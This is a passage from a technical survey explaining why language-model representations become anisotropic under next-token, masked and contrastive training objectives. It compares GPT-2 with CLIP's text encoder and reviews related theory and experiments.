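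The bound also holds for masked prediction, where the context is the words on both sides. Adding the same vector to every output vector changes neither the predictions nor the distances between output vectors, so it doesn't affect the bound. Accurate prediction therefore constrains which tokens are neighbours, but not how far the output vectors as a group lie from the origin.

These results apply only to the last layer. The loss affects earlier layers only through the layers above them, and Godey and colleagues note that even if cross-entropy pushes rare items away at the output, it is unclear why hidden states in earlier layers should drift as well.

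## Theory: what masked and contrastive objectives reward

Masked language modelling ends in the same softmax as next-token prediction, so its gradients have the same form. The only difference is that the context includes the words after the gap. The lookup-table analysis of next-token prediction treats contexts as labels, so it should apply here too. Gaps that allow the same words should end up with hidden states in nearly the same direction, another case of subspace collapse. Wang notes that under both objectives, prediction alone fixes the vectors only up to an equivalence class. The angles are therefore no more constrained than in next-token prediction.

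The two objectives do differ in which contexts share targets, and this could affect the geometry.

### Prediction as matrix factorization

Cross-entropy is hard to analyse for a whole dataset at once. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, therefore replace it with a simpler loss that also raises the score of the right token and holds down the others. Let $P(c,y)$ be the share of training examples in which context $c$ has target $y$. The *spectral loss* is

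$$-2\sum_{c,y} P(c,y)\, u_y \cdot h_c + \sum_{c,y} P(c)P(y)\,(u_y \cdot h_c)^2.$$

(Omitting the factor 2 only changes the scale of the solution.) If every score could be set freely, the best choice would be $u_y \cdot h_c = P(c,y)/(P(c)P(y))$, the ratio of how often the pair occurs to how often it would occur by chance. If "pie" makes up 0.1% of all targets but half of those after "the best apple", the ideal score is 500. The stand-in objective gives such large ratios much more weight than real training does, because cross-entropy works with log probabilities.

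A real model has too few dimensions to fit every ratio. Completing the square shows that the loss equals, up to a constant, the squared error in approximating the matrix

$$\bar A_{c,y} = \frac{P(c,y)}{\sqrt{P(c)P(y)}}$$

by a product of hidden states and output vectors, each rescaled by the square root of its probability. With $t$ dimensions, the best approximation keeps the $t$ largest singular values $\sigma_j$. This holds for both CLM and MLM, which differ only in the contexts and targets that fill the matrix.

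The singular values, which lie between 0 and 1, describe how well the data hang together. Draw a link between each context and each of its targets. The number of singular values equal to 1 is the number of unconnected pieces in this network, and the smaller the rest are, the more tightly each piece is linked. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the error of a linear classifier trained on the frozen hidden states:

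$$\text{error} \le c_1 \sum_{j > t} \sigma_j^4 + c_2\, \alpha.$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the context and its target belong to different classes. The sum covers the directions that didn't fit into the hidden state, and a direction adds little to it if its singular value is small.

### Ten tokens, four of them masked

To compare the objectives, Zhang and colleagues use a toy language. Each text belongs to one of $r$ classes and has $s$ tokens. Each position draws its token evenly from a small vocabulary that no other position or class uses. They prove that $r$ singular values equal 1 under both objectives, and that the next $r(s-1)$ are

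$$\sigma = 1 \ \text{(CLM)}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-\rho)}{s\rho\,(s-1)}} \ \text{(MLM)},$$

where $\rho$ is the masked share. All others are zero. For ten tokens with 40% masked, six are visible and four are hidden, so the MLM value is $\sqrt{6/(4 \cdot 9)} \approx 0.41$.

The value 0.41 can be derived from a random walk that starts at a token, moves to a random context that has that token as a target, and then moves to a random target of that context. Under masking, each context has four targets, so the walk returns to its starting position with probability 1/4 and lands on each of the other nine positions with probability 1/12. The difference between these probabilities is 1/6, and its square root is about 0.41. Under CLM, each context has targets at only one position, so the walk always returns to its starting position and the difference is 1.

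Each lost direction therefore adds 1 to the sum in the error bound under CLM, but only 1/36 under MLM. With two classes and a ten-dimensional hidden state, ten of the twenty directions with nonzero singular values are lost, so the sum is 10 under CLM and 0.28 under MLM. With twenty dimensions, none are lost, so both sums are zero and masking has no advantage.

If only one token is masked, the formula gives $\sqrt{9/(1 \cdot 9)} = 1$, the same as for CLM. The advantage therefore comes from having several targets per context, not from seeing the words on both sides. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training a left-to-right model to predict a token drawn at random from the next two. This raised the average score after fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 74.1 to 76.0. In a similar experiment on images, linear classifiers reached 56.2% accuracy with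 one possible target, 59.4% with two and 58.8% with four, so adding targets doesn't always help.

The toy language exaggerates the difference between the objectives. Because each position has its own vocabulary, prefixes of different lengths never share a target. In real text "pie" can be the seventh word or the seventieth, so next-token prediction links prefixes of many lengths too.

### The check on real text

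For real text the matrix is far too large to compute, so Zhang and colleagues used the similarity of hidden features as a substitute. They trained a GPT and a BERT model of the same scale on part of the Pile, a large text corpus. From each model they took 8,000 feature vectors, computed the inner product of every pair, and plotted the 100,000 largest. The values were clearly higher for BERT, the masked model.

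This fits the theory but is weak evidence about anisotropy. The plot covers only the most similar 0.3% of about 32 million pairs. Inner products also grow with vector length, so a model with longer vectors could score higher even if its angles were the same. And the attention mask probably changed along with the loss.

### When similarity helps and when it hurts

Zhang and colleagues treat high similarity between texts as a benefit, while researchers who study anisotropy treat it as a defect. Both views can be right because they concern different pairs of texts.

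Suppose there are ten equally common classes. In model A, two texts from the same class have cosine 0.9 and two from different classes have cosine 0. In model B, every pair has cosine 0.9. Model A is excellent for classification, while model B has the narrow cone that people worry about. The average cosine is 0.09 in model A and 0.9 in model B. But the most similar 0.3% of pairs all have cosine 0.9 in both models, so a plot of only those pairs would look the same for both.

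The second term of the error bound reflects the same distinction. If every context had the same distribution of targets, all singular values except the first would be zero and the first term would vanish. But all hidden states would point in the same direction, so no classifier could separate the classes. In that case $\alpha$ would be large, since with ten equal classes, context and target would disagree 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is negligible, which is doubtful for real text, where "the" follows contexts on every topic and so links them all. Extra links help only if they mostly connect contexts of the same class.

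The theory also doesn't determine the average cosine between hidden states, because the stretch described by the singular values can be in the hidden states, the output vectors, or both. In the ten-token example, given enough dimensions and no other stretch, the hidden states of two random contexts of the same class have an average cosine of 0.10 under CLM. Under MLM, the average is 0.40 if the stretch is entirely in the hidden states, 0.21 if it is split equally, and 0.10 if it is entirely in the output vectors. So the theory gives some reason to expect masked models to have more similar hidden states within a class, but the size of the effect depends on how the stretch is divided, which the loss doesn't determine.

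### What masked prediction leaves open

In the plain form of MLM, the loss doesn't depend on the last hidden state at a visible word, because no prediction or later layer uses it. BERT does predict a few visible words, because it leaves some of its target words in place. Researchers usually measure BERT on ordinary text with no masked words, so the last-layer vectors they see are largely a by-product of weights that training tuned for other positions.

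*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (2023) shows theoretically that MLM necessarily reserves some dimensions exclusively for the placeholder that fills the gaps. When a text has no gaps, these dimensions are inactive, so the real tokens use fewer dimensions than the model has. The loss is worse in deeper layers, where the placeholder's vectors take up more dimensions. The analysis predicts that BERT-like models' representations of ordinary text have reduced rank, but not that they share a common offset.

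In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) point out that MLM also barely determines how common each broad kind of text is. Suppose half of all texts are code and half are prose, and a model has learned both perfectly but assumes 90% of texts are code. If the model sees no words, this mistake raises the loss by 0.51. If the visible words identify the kind of text with 99.9% certainty, it raises the loss by only about 0.004. Cai and Shi prove that the penalty can shrink exponentially with the number of visible words when larger contexts identify the kind of text more and more reliably.

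Training with masks that sometimes hide nearly all of a text restores the signal about the overall shares of code and prose. Training for diffusion language models can include such masks, since these models learn to reconstruct texts with varying fractions of their tokens removed. The result concerns probabilities rather than vectors, but it suggests that BERT-style training offers little reward for storing these overall shares in a model's hidden states.

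### Splitting the contrastive loss

A contrastive loss has no output vectors that could compensate for stretching the representations, so it constrains the angles between them much more tightly than a masked objective does. Wang and Isola worked out what the loss rewards when there are many non-matching examples.

Let $f(x)$ be the unit-length vector of a text $x$, $x^+$ its matching partner and $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ random other texts. Splitting the logarithm in InfoNCE gives

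$$L = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(e^{f(x) \cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x) \cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}\Big).$$

Now take a factor $M$ out of the large bracket. This adds $\log M$ to the loss and divides everything inside by $M$. As $M$ grows, the partner's share of the bracket goes to zero and the average over sampled texts approaches the average over all texts:

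$$L - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x) \cdot f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

The first term rewards *alignment*. Since $|f(x) - f(x^+)|^2 = 2 - 2 f(x) \cdot f(x^+)$, this term is smallest when the vectors of every matching pair coincide. The second term rewards *uniformity*. If the model can spread its vectors evenly over the sphere, this term is smallest exactly when it does so. With a finite dataset the two goals conflict, because perfect alignment puts all versions of a text at a single point, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere.

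The distance from this limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so using a hundred times as many non-matching examples reduces it about tenfold. Some image models use 65,536 non-matching examples. SimCSE with the smaller BERT uses batches of only 64 sentences, and Gao and colleagues found that batch size mattered little once they tuned the learning rate. They suspect this is because SimCSE starts from a pretrained model.

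If only alignment and uniformity mattered, training directly on these two measures should work as well as training on the contrastive loss. On a set of small images, direct training reached 81.2% accuracy and the contrastive loss 80.5%. Wang and Isola also trained 108 recurrent networks on text from books, using neighbouring sentences as matching pairs. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the best contrastive model reached 77.5% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best model trained on the two measures alone. On product reviews, the figures were 83.9% and 81.0%. For text, alignment and uniformity may therefore miss part of what the contrastive loss does with a finite number of examples.

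### Reading the uniformity score

The second term is closely related to the uniformity score. For unit vectors, $-t|x-y|^2 = 2t\, x \cdot y - 2t$, so the score with $t = 1/(2\tau)$ differs from the second term only by a constant and by whether the logarithm is taken before or after one of the averages. The usual $t = 2$ corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. SimCSE's temperature of 0.05 corresponds to $t = 10$, which puts more weight on the closest pairs than $t = 2$.

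With $t = 2$, the score is 0 if all vectors coincide. Its minimum approaches $-4$ as the dimension grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which makes their squared distance about 2. The minimum is about $-3.99$ in 768 dimensions but only $-1.6$ on a circle, so scores are comparable only between vectors of similar dimension. If every pair has the same cosine $c$, the score is $-4(1-c)$, which is $-2$ for a cosine of 0.5 and $-0.4$ for 0.9.

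### What the temperature does

The temperature determines how the loss divides its push among the non-matching texts. According to Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, the share that falls on text $j$ is

$$\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)},$$

where $s_j$ is its cosine with the text in question and the sum runs over all non-matching texts. Take two unrelated sentences whose cosines with the pie sentence are 0.5 and 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the closer one gets 69% of the push. At $\tau = 0.05$ it gets 99.97%.

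At very high temperatures, the loss pushes all non-matching texts away equally, and the uniformity term becomes the average dot product between embeddings. This average is just as low when the embeddings lie along a line centred on the origin as when they spread evenly in all directions. The loss therefore still removes a common offset but no longer evens out the spread around the centre.

Wang and Liu trained the same image network at several temperatures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They also trained it on the simple loss that remains in the high-temperature limit. The table gives their results, with the sign of uniformity changed so that lower values mean a more even spread.

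| Temperature | Uniformity | Average cosine within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −3.86 | 0.04 | 79.8% |
| 0.3 | −3.60 | 0.18 | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | −3.17 | 0.33 | 82.7% |
| 1.0 | −2.96 | 0.37 | 82.2% |
| High-temperature limit | −1.68 | 0.61 | 74.8% |

The first four rows use the same objective and pairs, but their geometry differs a great deal. The most evenly spread vectors are also not the best ones. At a temperature of 0.07, the loss mainly pushes each image away from its nearest neighbours, which often show the same kind of thing, and the vectors for images of one class end up almost perpendicular to each other. On text, Gao and colleagues got their best similarity score at a temperature of 0.05 and a far lower one at 1.

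Wang and Liu also point out that the loss stays the same if two examples swap places and their matching partners move with them. If "cherry pie" lies near "apple pie" and "tax law" lies far away, swapping "cherry pie" and "tax law" in this way doesn't change the loss. So when the matching pairs are just two copies of the same text, the loss alone doesn't determine which different texts should be neighbours. That has to come from the network's tendency to give similar inputs similar vectors, or from earlier training. Token prediction, by contrast, constrains which contexts are neighbours but leaves the overall spread largely open.

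### Does the loss flatten the singular values?

Gao and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss flattens the singular values of the sentence vectors. Take $n$ sentences with unit vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the uniformity term satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{h_i \cdot h_j/\tau}\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\tau n^2} \sum_{i,j} h_i \cdot h_j.$$

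The sum on the right adds all the entries in the table of cosines between sentences. The eigenvalues of this table are the squared singular values of the stacked sentence vectors, and they add up to $n$ because every sentence has cosine 1 with itself. If all the cosines are positive, the largest eigenvalue is at most the sum of the entries. Gao and colleagues conclude that lowering the loss lowers the largest eigenvalue, so the others must grow to keep the total at $n$.

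The conclusion is plausible, but this argument doesn't prove it. If all the cosines are positive, their sum is at least $n$, because the diagonal entries add up to $n$. No eigenvalue can exceed $n$, so using the sum as an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue adds no constraint. The sum also measures only the common offset, as the average cosine does. If the vectors lie on a line and are centred at the origin, the sum is 0 even though the largest eigenvalue is at its maximum, $n$. In effect, the inequality replaces the loss with its high-temperature limit.

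A different bound supports part of the argument. The largest eigenvalue is at least the sum of the matrix's entries divided by $n$. For 1,000 sentences with an average cosine of 0.5, it is therefore at least about 500, while all the eigenvalues sum to 1,000. The singular values can't be flat until the offset is gone, and a contrastive loss does reduce the offset.

Expanding the uniformity term shows that the loss evens out the remaining spread as well. For cosines that are small compared with $\tau$, the first-order part is $|m|^2/\tau$, where $m$ is the mean vector. If the mean is zero, the leading part is

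$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_k \lambda_k^2 = \frac{1}{2\tau^2 P},$$

where the variances $\lambda_k$ along the principal directions add up to 1 and $P$ is the participation ratio. At $\tau = 0.5$, vectors that spread evenly over only ten directions incur a penalty of about 0.2, compared with 0.003 for 768 directions. An offset that gives an average cosine of 0.5 costs at least 1. At this temperature, then, the loss penalizes a large offset much more than a moderately uneven spread. Lower temperatures shift the balance towards the spread, because the second penalty grows with $1/\tau^2$ and the first only with $1/\tau$.

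All this applies to the one vector per sentence that enters the loss. When trained without labelled data, SimCSE passes this vector through an extra layer, which it drops after training. The contrastive loss affects the hidden states of individual words only indirectly, just as MLM affects those of visible words only through the masked positions. The table below lists the pressures each loss puts on the vectors that enter it directly, and what it leaves unconstrained.

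| Objective | Pulls together | Pushes apart | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | A context and the output vector of its next token; indirectly, contexts with the same possible next tokens | A context and the output vectors of other tokens, most strongly the likely ones | Any linear stretch of the hidden states that the output vectors can undo, and with it the average cosine and effective rank |
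| MLM | A gap and the output vector of the missing token; indirectly, gaps with the same possible fillers | A gap and the output vectors of wrong fillers, most strongly the likely ones | The same stretch; the last hidden states of visible words; to a large extent, the overall shares of different kinds of text |
| Contrastive | The two vectors of a matching pair | All non-matching vectors, with more weight on the nearest ones at low temperature | Rotations of the whole cloud; vector lengths; which non-matching texts become neighbours |

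## A natural experiment: GPT-2 and the text encoder of CLIP

Next-token prediction leaves the angles between hidden states largely unconstrained, whereas a contrastive loss acts on them directly. If this difference matters in practice, two networks with the same architecture should develop different geometry when trained on these two objectives. OpenAI happened to train such a pair: GPT-2 and the text encoder of CLIP (2021), a model that classifies images by comparing them with written labels. The encoder has GPT-2's architecture and causal mask, but it learned to match captions to images, while GPT-2 learned to predict the next token of web pages.

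*Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compares GPT-2 and CLIP's text encoder layer by layer. It finds that CLIP's vectors are much less anisotropic than GPT-2's and agree better with human judgements of meaning, and it attributes both differences to the pretraining objective.

### How CLIP's text encoder learns

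Suppose the pie sentence is the caption of a photograph. CLIP puts a start token before it and an end token after it. Under a causal mask only the end token can attend to the whole caption, so CLIP takes the last hidden state at that position, multiplies it by a learned matrix and scales the result to length 1. A separate image encoder turns the photograph into a vector of the same size. The loss is the average of two InfoNCE losses, one for finding the right caption for each image in a batch and one for finding the right image for each caption. Neither loss compares captions with each other or requires the model to predict a token. CLIP also learns the temperature $\tau$, which ends up at 0.01.

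### The difference in spread

Wolfe and Caliskan took the sentences of the semantic similarity tests from 2012 to 2016, as Ethayarajh had done, and dropped those too long for CLIP. From the remaining 36,000 or so, they drew 10,000 words at random and recorded each word's in-context hidden state at every layer of both models. At each layer, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of vectors, about 50 million, so sampling noise is negligible.

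| Word vectors | GPT-2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, top layer | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Average cosine, lowest value in any layer | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Share of length in the five largest coordinates, top layer | over 97% | 39% |

For vectors of length 1, the average cosine is the squared length of their mean, which is the offset they share. In GPT-2's top layer, this offset is therefore about five times as long as a vector's typical distance from the mean ($\sqrt{0.96/0.04} \approx 4.9$). In CLIP's top layer, the offset is about half as long as the typical distance. Wolfe and Caliskan didn't subtract the mean for any of these measures, so their result concerns the offset and doesn't show how evenly the vectors spread around it.

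A few coordinates may account for GPT-2's score. If five coordinates make up 97% of a vector's length, they make up 94% of its squared length. If most GPT-2 vectors also have similar values in the same five coordinates, those coordinates alone produce an average cosine of about 0.94.

The top-layer comparison is also imperfect, because CLIP's loss uses the top-layer vector only at the end token, and no later layer uses the others. CLIP's top-layer word vectors are therefore a by-product of weights trained for another position, much like BERT's last hidden states at visible words, whereas GPT-2 uses every top-layer vector directly to make a prediction. The lower layers make a fairer comparison, because later layers use their word vectors in both models. The gap is clear there too, since CLIP stays below 0.25 in every layer and GPT-2 never falls below 0.55.

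Wolfe and Caliskan represented each sentence by the hidden state at its end token. On the STS benchmark, a semantic similarity test drawn from news, forums and captions, the average cosine similarity between sentences in CLIP falls from 0.98 to 0.25 from the lower layers to the higher ones, while in GPT-2 it never drops below 0.97.

Similarity between sentences starts near 1 in both models because every sentence ends in the same token, so the first hidden states differ only in their position vectors. Attention has to add the sentence's content to that token, and CLIP's loss depends entirely on its doing so. GPT-2's loss doesn't reward this, because in its training data the end token separates unrelated documents, and the text before it doesn't help to predict the text after it. The figure of 0.97 therefore shows that GPT-2 never learned to use this token as a summary, but it is poor evidence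 about how GPT-2 represents sentences at other tokens.

### The difference in meaning

Wolfe and Caliskan tested how well each model represents word meaning by giving it single words on their own. Four of their tests correlate the cosine similarities between word vectors with human similarity ratings. ValNorm instead measures how well the vectors reflect human ratings of a word's pleasantness. The table shows results from each model's best layer.

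| Test | GPT-2, bare word | GPT-2, with boundary tokens | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 (65 noun pairs) | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| SimVerb-3500 (verbs only) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ValNorm | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The input format accounts for much of GPT-2's weakness. CLIP normally receives a word between a start and an end token, while GPT-2 normally receives the bare word. Adding the same boundary tokens to GPT-2's input raised its RG65 score in layer 7 from 0.01 to 0.44. Even with these tokens, the test probably favours CLIP, since a single word resembles a short caption more than a web page.

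CLIP's lead is also much larger on the noun pairs of RG65 (0.44) than on verbs (0.09), as one would expect if CLIP mostly learned about things visible in photographs. RG65 is small, so its scores are imprecise (a 95% interval for CLIP is roughly 0.8 to 0.93), but a gap of 0.44 is too large to be noise.

On the STS benchmark, CLIP's top layer reaches 0.73, while no GPT-2 layer exceeds 0.45. To represent a sentence with GPT-2, Wolfe and Caliskan tried the end token and the sentence's own last token, but not the mean over all tokens, a common choice for models without a trained summary token. The comparison is therefore between a vector that CLIP's loss shaped directly and two GPT-2 vectors that weren't trained to summarize the sentence.

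*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP's text encoders do worse than BERT and RoBERTa on language-understanding benchmarks such as GLUE, so CLIP is not better at language in general.

### What else differs between the two models

The two networks have the same basic design and twelve layers each, but they differ in much more than the loss.

| | GPT-2 small | CLIP's text encoder |
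|---|---|---|
| Training text | Web pages | Image captions, with a similar total word count |
| Images in training | No | Yes |
| Parameters | 124 million | 63 million |
| Dimensions of a hidden state | 768 | 512 |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 77 tokens |
| Where the loss applies | Every position | The end token |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP models on the same captions with text encoders of 3 to 145 million parameters. The larger encoders generally spread their caption vectors more evenly. Causal models can show the same trend. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) describes the two smaller GPT-2 models as severely anisotropic and the two larger ones as isotropic. If size explained the difference, CLIP's encoder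 should be more anisotropic than GPT-2, because it has half as many parameters. The number of dimensions shouldn't matter much either, since evenly spread vectors have an average cosine of 0 in both 512 and 768 dimensions.

Training settings are harder to rule out as a cause. When Char and colleagues doubled the weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) on oversized text encoders, the caption vectors typically became less uniform, even with the same loss and captions. This comparison has only one CLIP model and one GPT-2 model, trained separately, so any such setting could contribute to the difference between them.

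The training text could also matter. Captions are short and mostly describe concrete things, and this comparison doesn't show what GPT-2's geometry would be after training on captions alone.

CLIP's objective differs from GPT-2's in being contrastive and in using images, and Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. They suggest that images may lead the model to encode meaning because images have no grammar, but that a contrastive objective on text alone might be enough. The second suggestion has some support, since Gao and colleagues reduced anisotropy in BERT with SimCSE, which uses no images.

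Zhao, Ono and colleagues (2023), in *On the Language Encoder of Contrastive Cross-modal Models*, trained CLIP from scratch on 2.8 million captioned images, with and without an added SimCSE loss that contrasts captions with each other. The added loss made the caption vectors more uniform, so matching captions to images had left some unevenness. But it also moved the caption vectors further from those of their images. The average score on seven semantic similarity tests rose slightly, from 55.5 to 57.6.

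In theory, the training objective could explain why the geometry of GPT-2 differs from that of CLIP's text encoder. Next-token prediction requires a bias towards frequent words, which GPT-2 can store in an offset shared by its hidden states. CLIP doesn't need this bias because it doesn't predict tokens. But if the larger GPT-2 models are isotropic, next-token prediction doesn't force a large offset in the hidden states.

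CLIP's text encoder shows that a GPT-2-style network with a causal mask need not be highly anisotropic, as Wolfe and Caliskan argue. Their stronger conclusion, that the pretraining objective made the difference, is plausible but unproven. The comparison can't show that the contrastive loss was responsible, rather than the images or captions used in training.

### The cone that CLIP still has

CLIP is also less isotropic than the comparison with GPT-2 suggests. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2022) measured an average cosine of 0.51 between the vectors of 5,000 captions from COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. Much of the difference from the 0.25 for STS sentences probably comes from the choice of texts, since COCO captions all describe similar scenes, and whatever the texts in a sample share becomes part of their common offset.

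An untrained text encoder with random weights had an even higher average cosine on the same captions, 0.67. On random token sequences the average was 0.41, so neither training nor skewed word frequencies are necessary for a cone. Liang and colleagues attribute the cone to the network's nonlinear steps. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative coordinate with zero. Applying it to two random vectors in many dimensions raises their cosine from about 0 to about $1/\pi \approx 0.32$, because no coordinate can be negative any more. Liang and colleagues prove that a random layer with ReLU makes most pairs of vectors more similar, and in their simulations the effect builds up with depth.

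This complicates the comparison with GPT-2. If both networks started with a large common offset, contrastive training may have reduced it in CLIP while next-token training left it in place or enlarged it in GPT-2. Wolfe and Caliskan measured only the trained models, so we can't use their data to distinguish these possibilities.

Liang and colleagues also found that CLIP places captions and images in separate regions of what is meant to be a shared space. They call this the *modality gap* and measure it as the distance between the mean caption vector and the mean image vector, which is 0.82. Since the average cosine is 0.51 between captions and 0.47 between images, this distance implies an average cosine of only about 0.15 between a random caption and a random image.

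A simple model shows why the contrastive loss tolerates such a gap. Let every caption vector be $a\,e_T + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,z$ and every image vector $a\,e_I + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,z'$. Here $e_T$ and $e_I$ are the fixed directions of the two offsets, $z$ and $z'$ carry the content, all four have length 1, and the offsets are perpendicular to the content. The cosine between a caption and an image is then

$$a^2\, e_T \cdot e_I + (1 - a^2)\, z \cdot z'.$$

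The offset term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the angle between the two offsets, so the two clouds can lie together or far apart. The size of the offsets matters only because larger offsets shrink the differences in content, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-a^2)$. With an average cosine of 0.5 within each cloud, the effective temperature rises from 0.01 to 0.02. A model that learns its own temperature can undo much of this increase by lowering $\tau$.

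In the real model, offset and content are less neatly separated. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's trained vectors to close the gap, the loss rose at a temperature of 0.01 but fell at higher temperatures. They also trained two models from scratch on COCO at a temperature of 0.01. In the first, which started from ordinary random weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they cut the initial gap to 0.04 by rotating the caption vectors onto the image vectors before training. Training then widened it to 0.75. Both the initial weights and the loss therefore contribute to the gap.

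Later studies attribute more of the gap to the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealized setting in which a gap appears even without the suspected causes, including different kinds of data and a gap at the start. Mager and Nassar (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two identically initialized encoders on a single kind of data and found that InfoNCE creates a gap at low temperatures. Adding non-matching pairs from within each modality, much as the extra caption loss does, reduced the gap. The cause is still in dispute. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also found that a gap emerges when training starts without one, but reports evidence that the contrastive loss can narrow it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training,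 mismatched pairs and biased training data.

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) examines the vectors before CLIP scales them to length 1. The caption vectors and image vectors each form a thin, tilted ellipsoidal shell whose centre lies away from the origin. For captions, the distance from the origin to the centre is 1.03 times the typical distance from the centre to the shell, and for images it is 0.94 times. With these ratios, the offset formula gives average cosines of $1.03^2/(1.03^2+1) \approx 0.51$ for captions and 0.47 for images, the same values that Liang and colleagues measured. Even after centring, the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others.

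Levi and Gilboa argue that the offset helps CLIP handle ambiguous captions. Many photographs fit "a man riding a wave", so a batch may contain several images that fit the caption but that the loss treats as mismatches. When a caption doesn't identify a single image, the model does better with a less confident prediction. An offset makes this easier because vectors near the mean direction have similar cosines with all the others. Consistent with this argument, common captions tend to lie near the mean.

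As a test, they shifted the image vectors as a group towards and away from the origin and recomputed the loss on 5,000 COCO pairs. Moving the vectors to the origin lowered the loss for pairs CLIP already matched correctly and raised it for the others. The total loss was lowest close to the vectors' actual position. This only partly supports the argument, because the rest of the network had adapted to that position during training, and a network trained without an offset might do equally well.

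### The experiment that would settle it

A controlled version of this experiment would train the same architecture four times: with and without a contrastive objective, and with and without images in each case. All four runs would use the same initial weights, captions, optimizer and training settings.

| | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Predict each caption from left to right | The same, with the image as extra context |
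| Contrast | Match captions of the same image | Match captions to images |

If the run without contrast or images had a low average cosine, the captions would be the likely explanation for CLIP's geometry. If the average cosine were low in both contrastive runs and high in both prediction runs, contrast would be responsible. A further run should predict only one token per caption, to check whether applying the loss at a single position, as CLIP does, affects the geometry. All the models should be tested on the same texts, before and after training, with and without subtracting the mean.

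No published study seems to have done all of this. *Learning Visually Grounded Sentence Representations* (2017) is an early related study that trains a sentence encoder to predict, from a caption, either the image or another caption of the same image. However, the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, so the result wouldn't transfer directly to GPT-2.

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas come closest in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023). They trained a six-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch on up to 2.1 million captions in three of the four ways, leaving out contrast between captions. The image features came from a frozen, separately trained network. They tested what the models had learned about words, but didn't report average cosine or any other measure of spread.

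Adding an image to the predictor's input barely changed its word-relatedness scores. They had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the text-only predictor, about the same as between two text-only runs with different random seeds (0.96). So images alone don't seem to change which words lie close together. A contrastive model trained on one caption word at a time had a correlation of only 0.70 with the text-only predictor. This lower correlation can't be attributed to the contrastive loss alone, because the model was also never given words in combination.

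The results also cast doubt on the idea that CLIP's objective gives it better word meanings. When data were scarce, the contrastive model trained on single words judged relatedness better than the next-token model, but with the full 2.1 million captions the next-token model was as good or better. Contrastive training on whole captions did significantly worse than on single words. Training both objectives on the same text did not reproduce CLIP's large lead over GPT-2 on word similarity, which suggests that much of that lead came from the training text, the scale or the input format.

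The experiment was far smaller than CLIP's training, which used about 400 million pairs. Zhuang and colleagues also used batches of 512 for the contrastive models and 128 for the others. A larger contrastive model that also trains its image encoder might still perform better than the others. There is not even this much controlled evidence about spread. Measuring the average cosines of the three trained models could provide it, but testing the effect of the contrast between captions would require a new training run.

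## What surveys of released models show

GPT-2 and CLIP's text encoder are only one pair of models, and surveys have found many other causal models that are less anisotropic than GPT-2. This suggests that next-token prediction doesn't cause strong anisotropy by itself, although the survey results depend heavily on which layer and measure the researchers chose.

### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

GPT-2's reputation for extreme anisotropy goes back to Ethayarajh, who compared it with BERT and ELMo (2018), a two-layer bidirectional LSTM. Ethayarajh ran all three models on sentences from the semantic similarity tests and averaged the cosine similarity over 1,000 random words at each layer.

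The average cosine was above zero everywhere except in ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and ignores the context. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with an average that stayed near 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed to almost 1 in layer 12. Higher layers were generally more anisotropic in BERT too, although its second-to-last layer was much more so than its last.

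The models' ranking by anisotropy doesn't follow their pretraining objectives. ELMo was less anisotropic than GPT-2, although both learn by next-token prediction. ELMo does this with two LSTMs, one reading left to right and the other right to left.

Ethayarajh also measured how much a word's vector depends on its context. The score is the average cosine similarity between the word's vectors in different sentences, minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words. A low score means strong dependence on context, and GPT-2's last layer scored close to zero. But if random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, the score can't exceed 0.01, so this result mostly repeats the finding about anisotropy.

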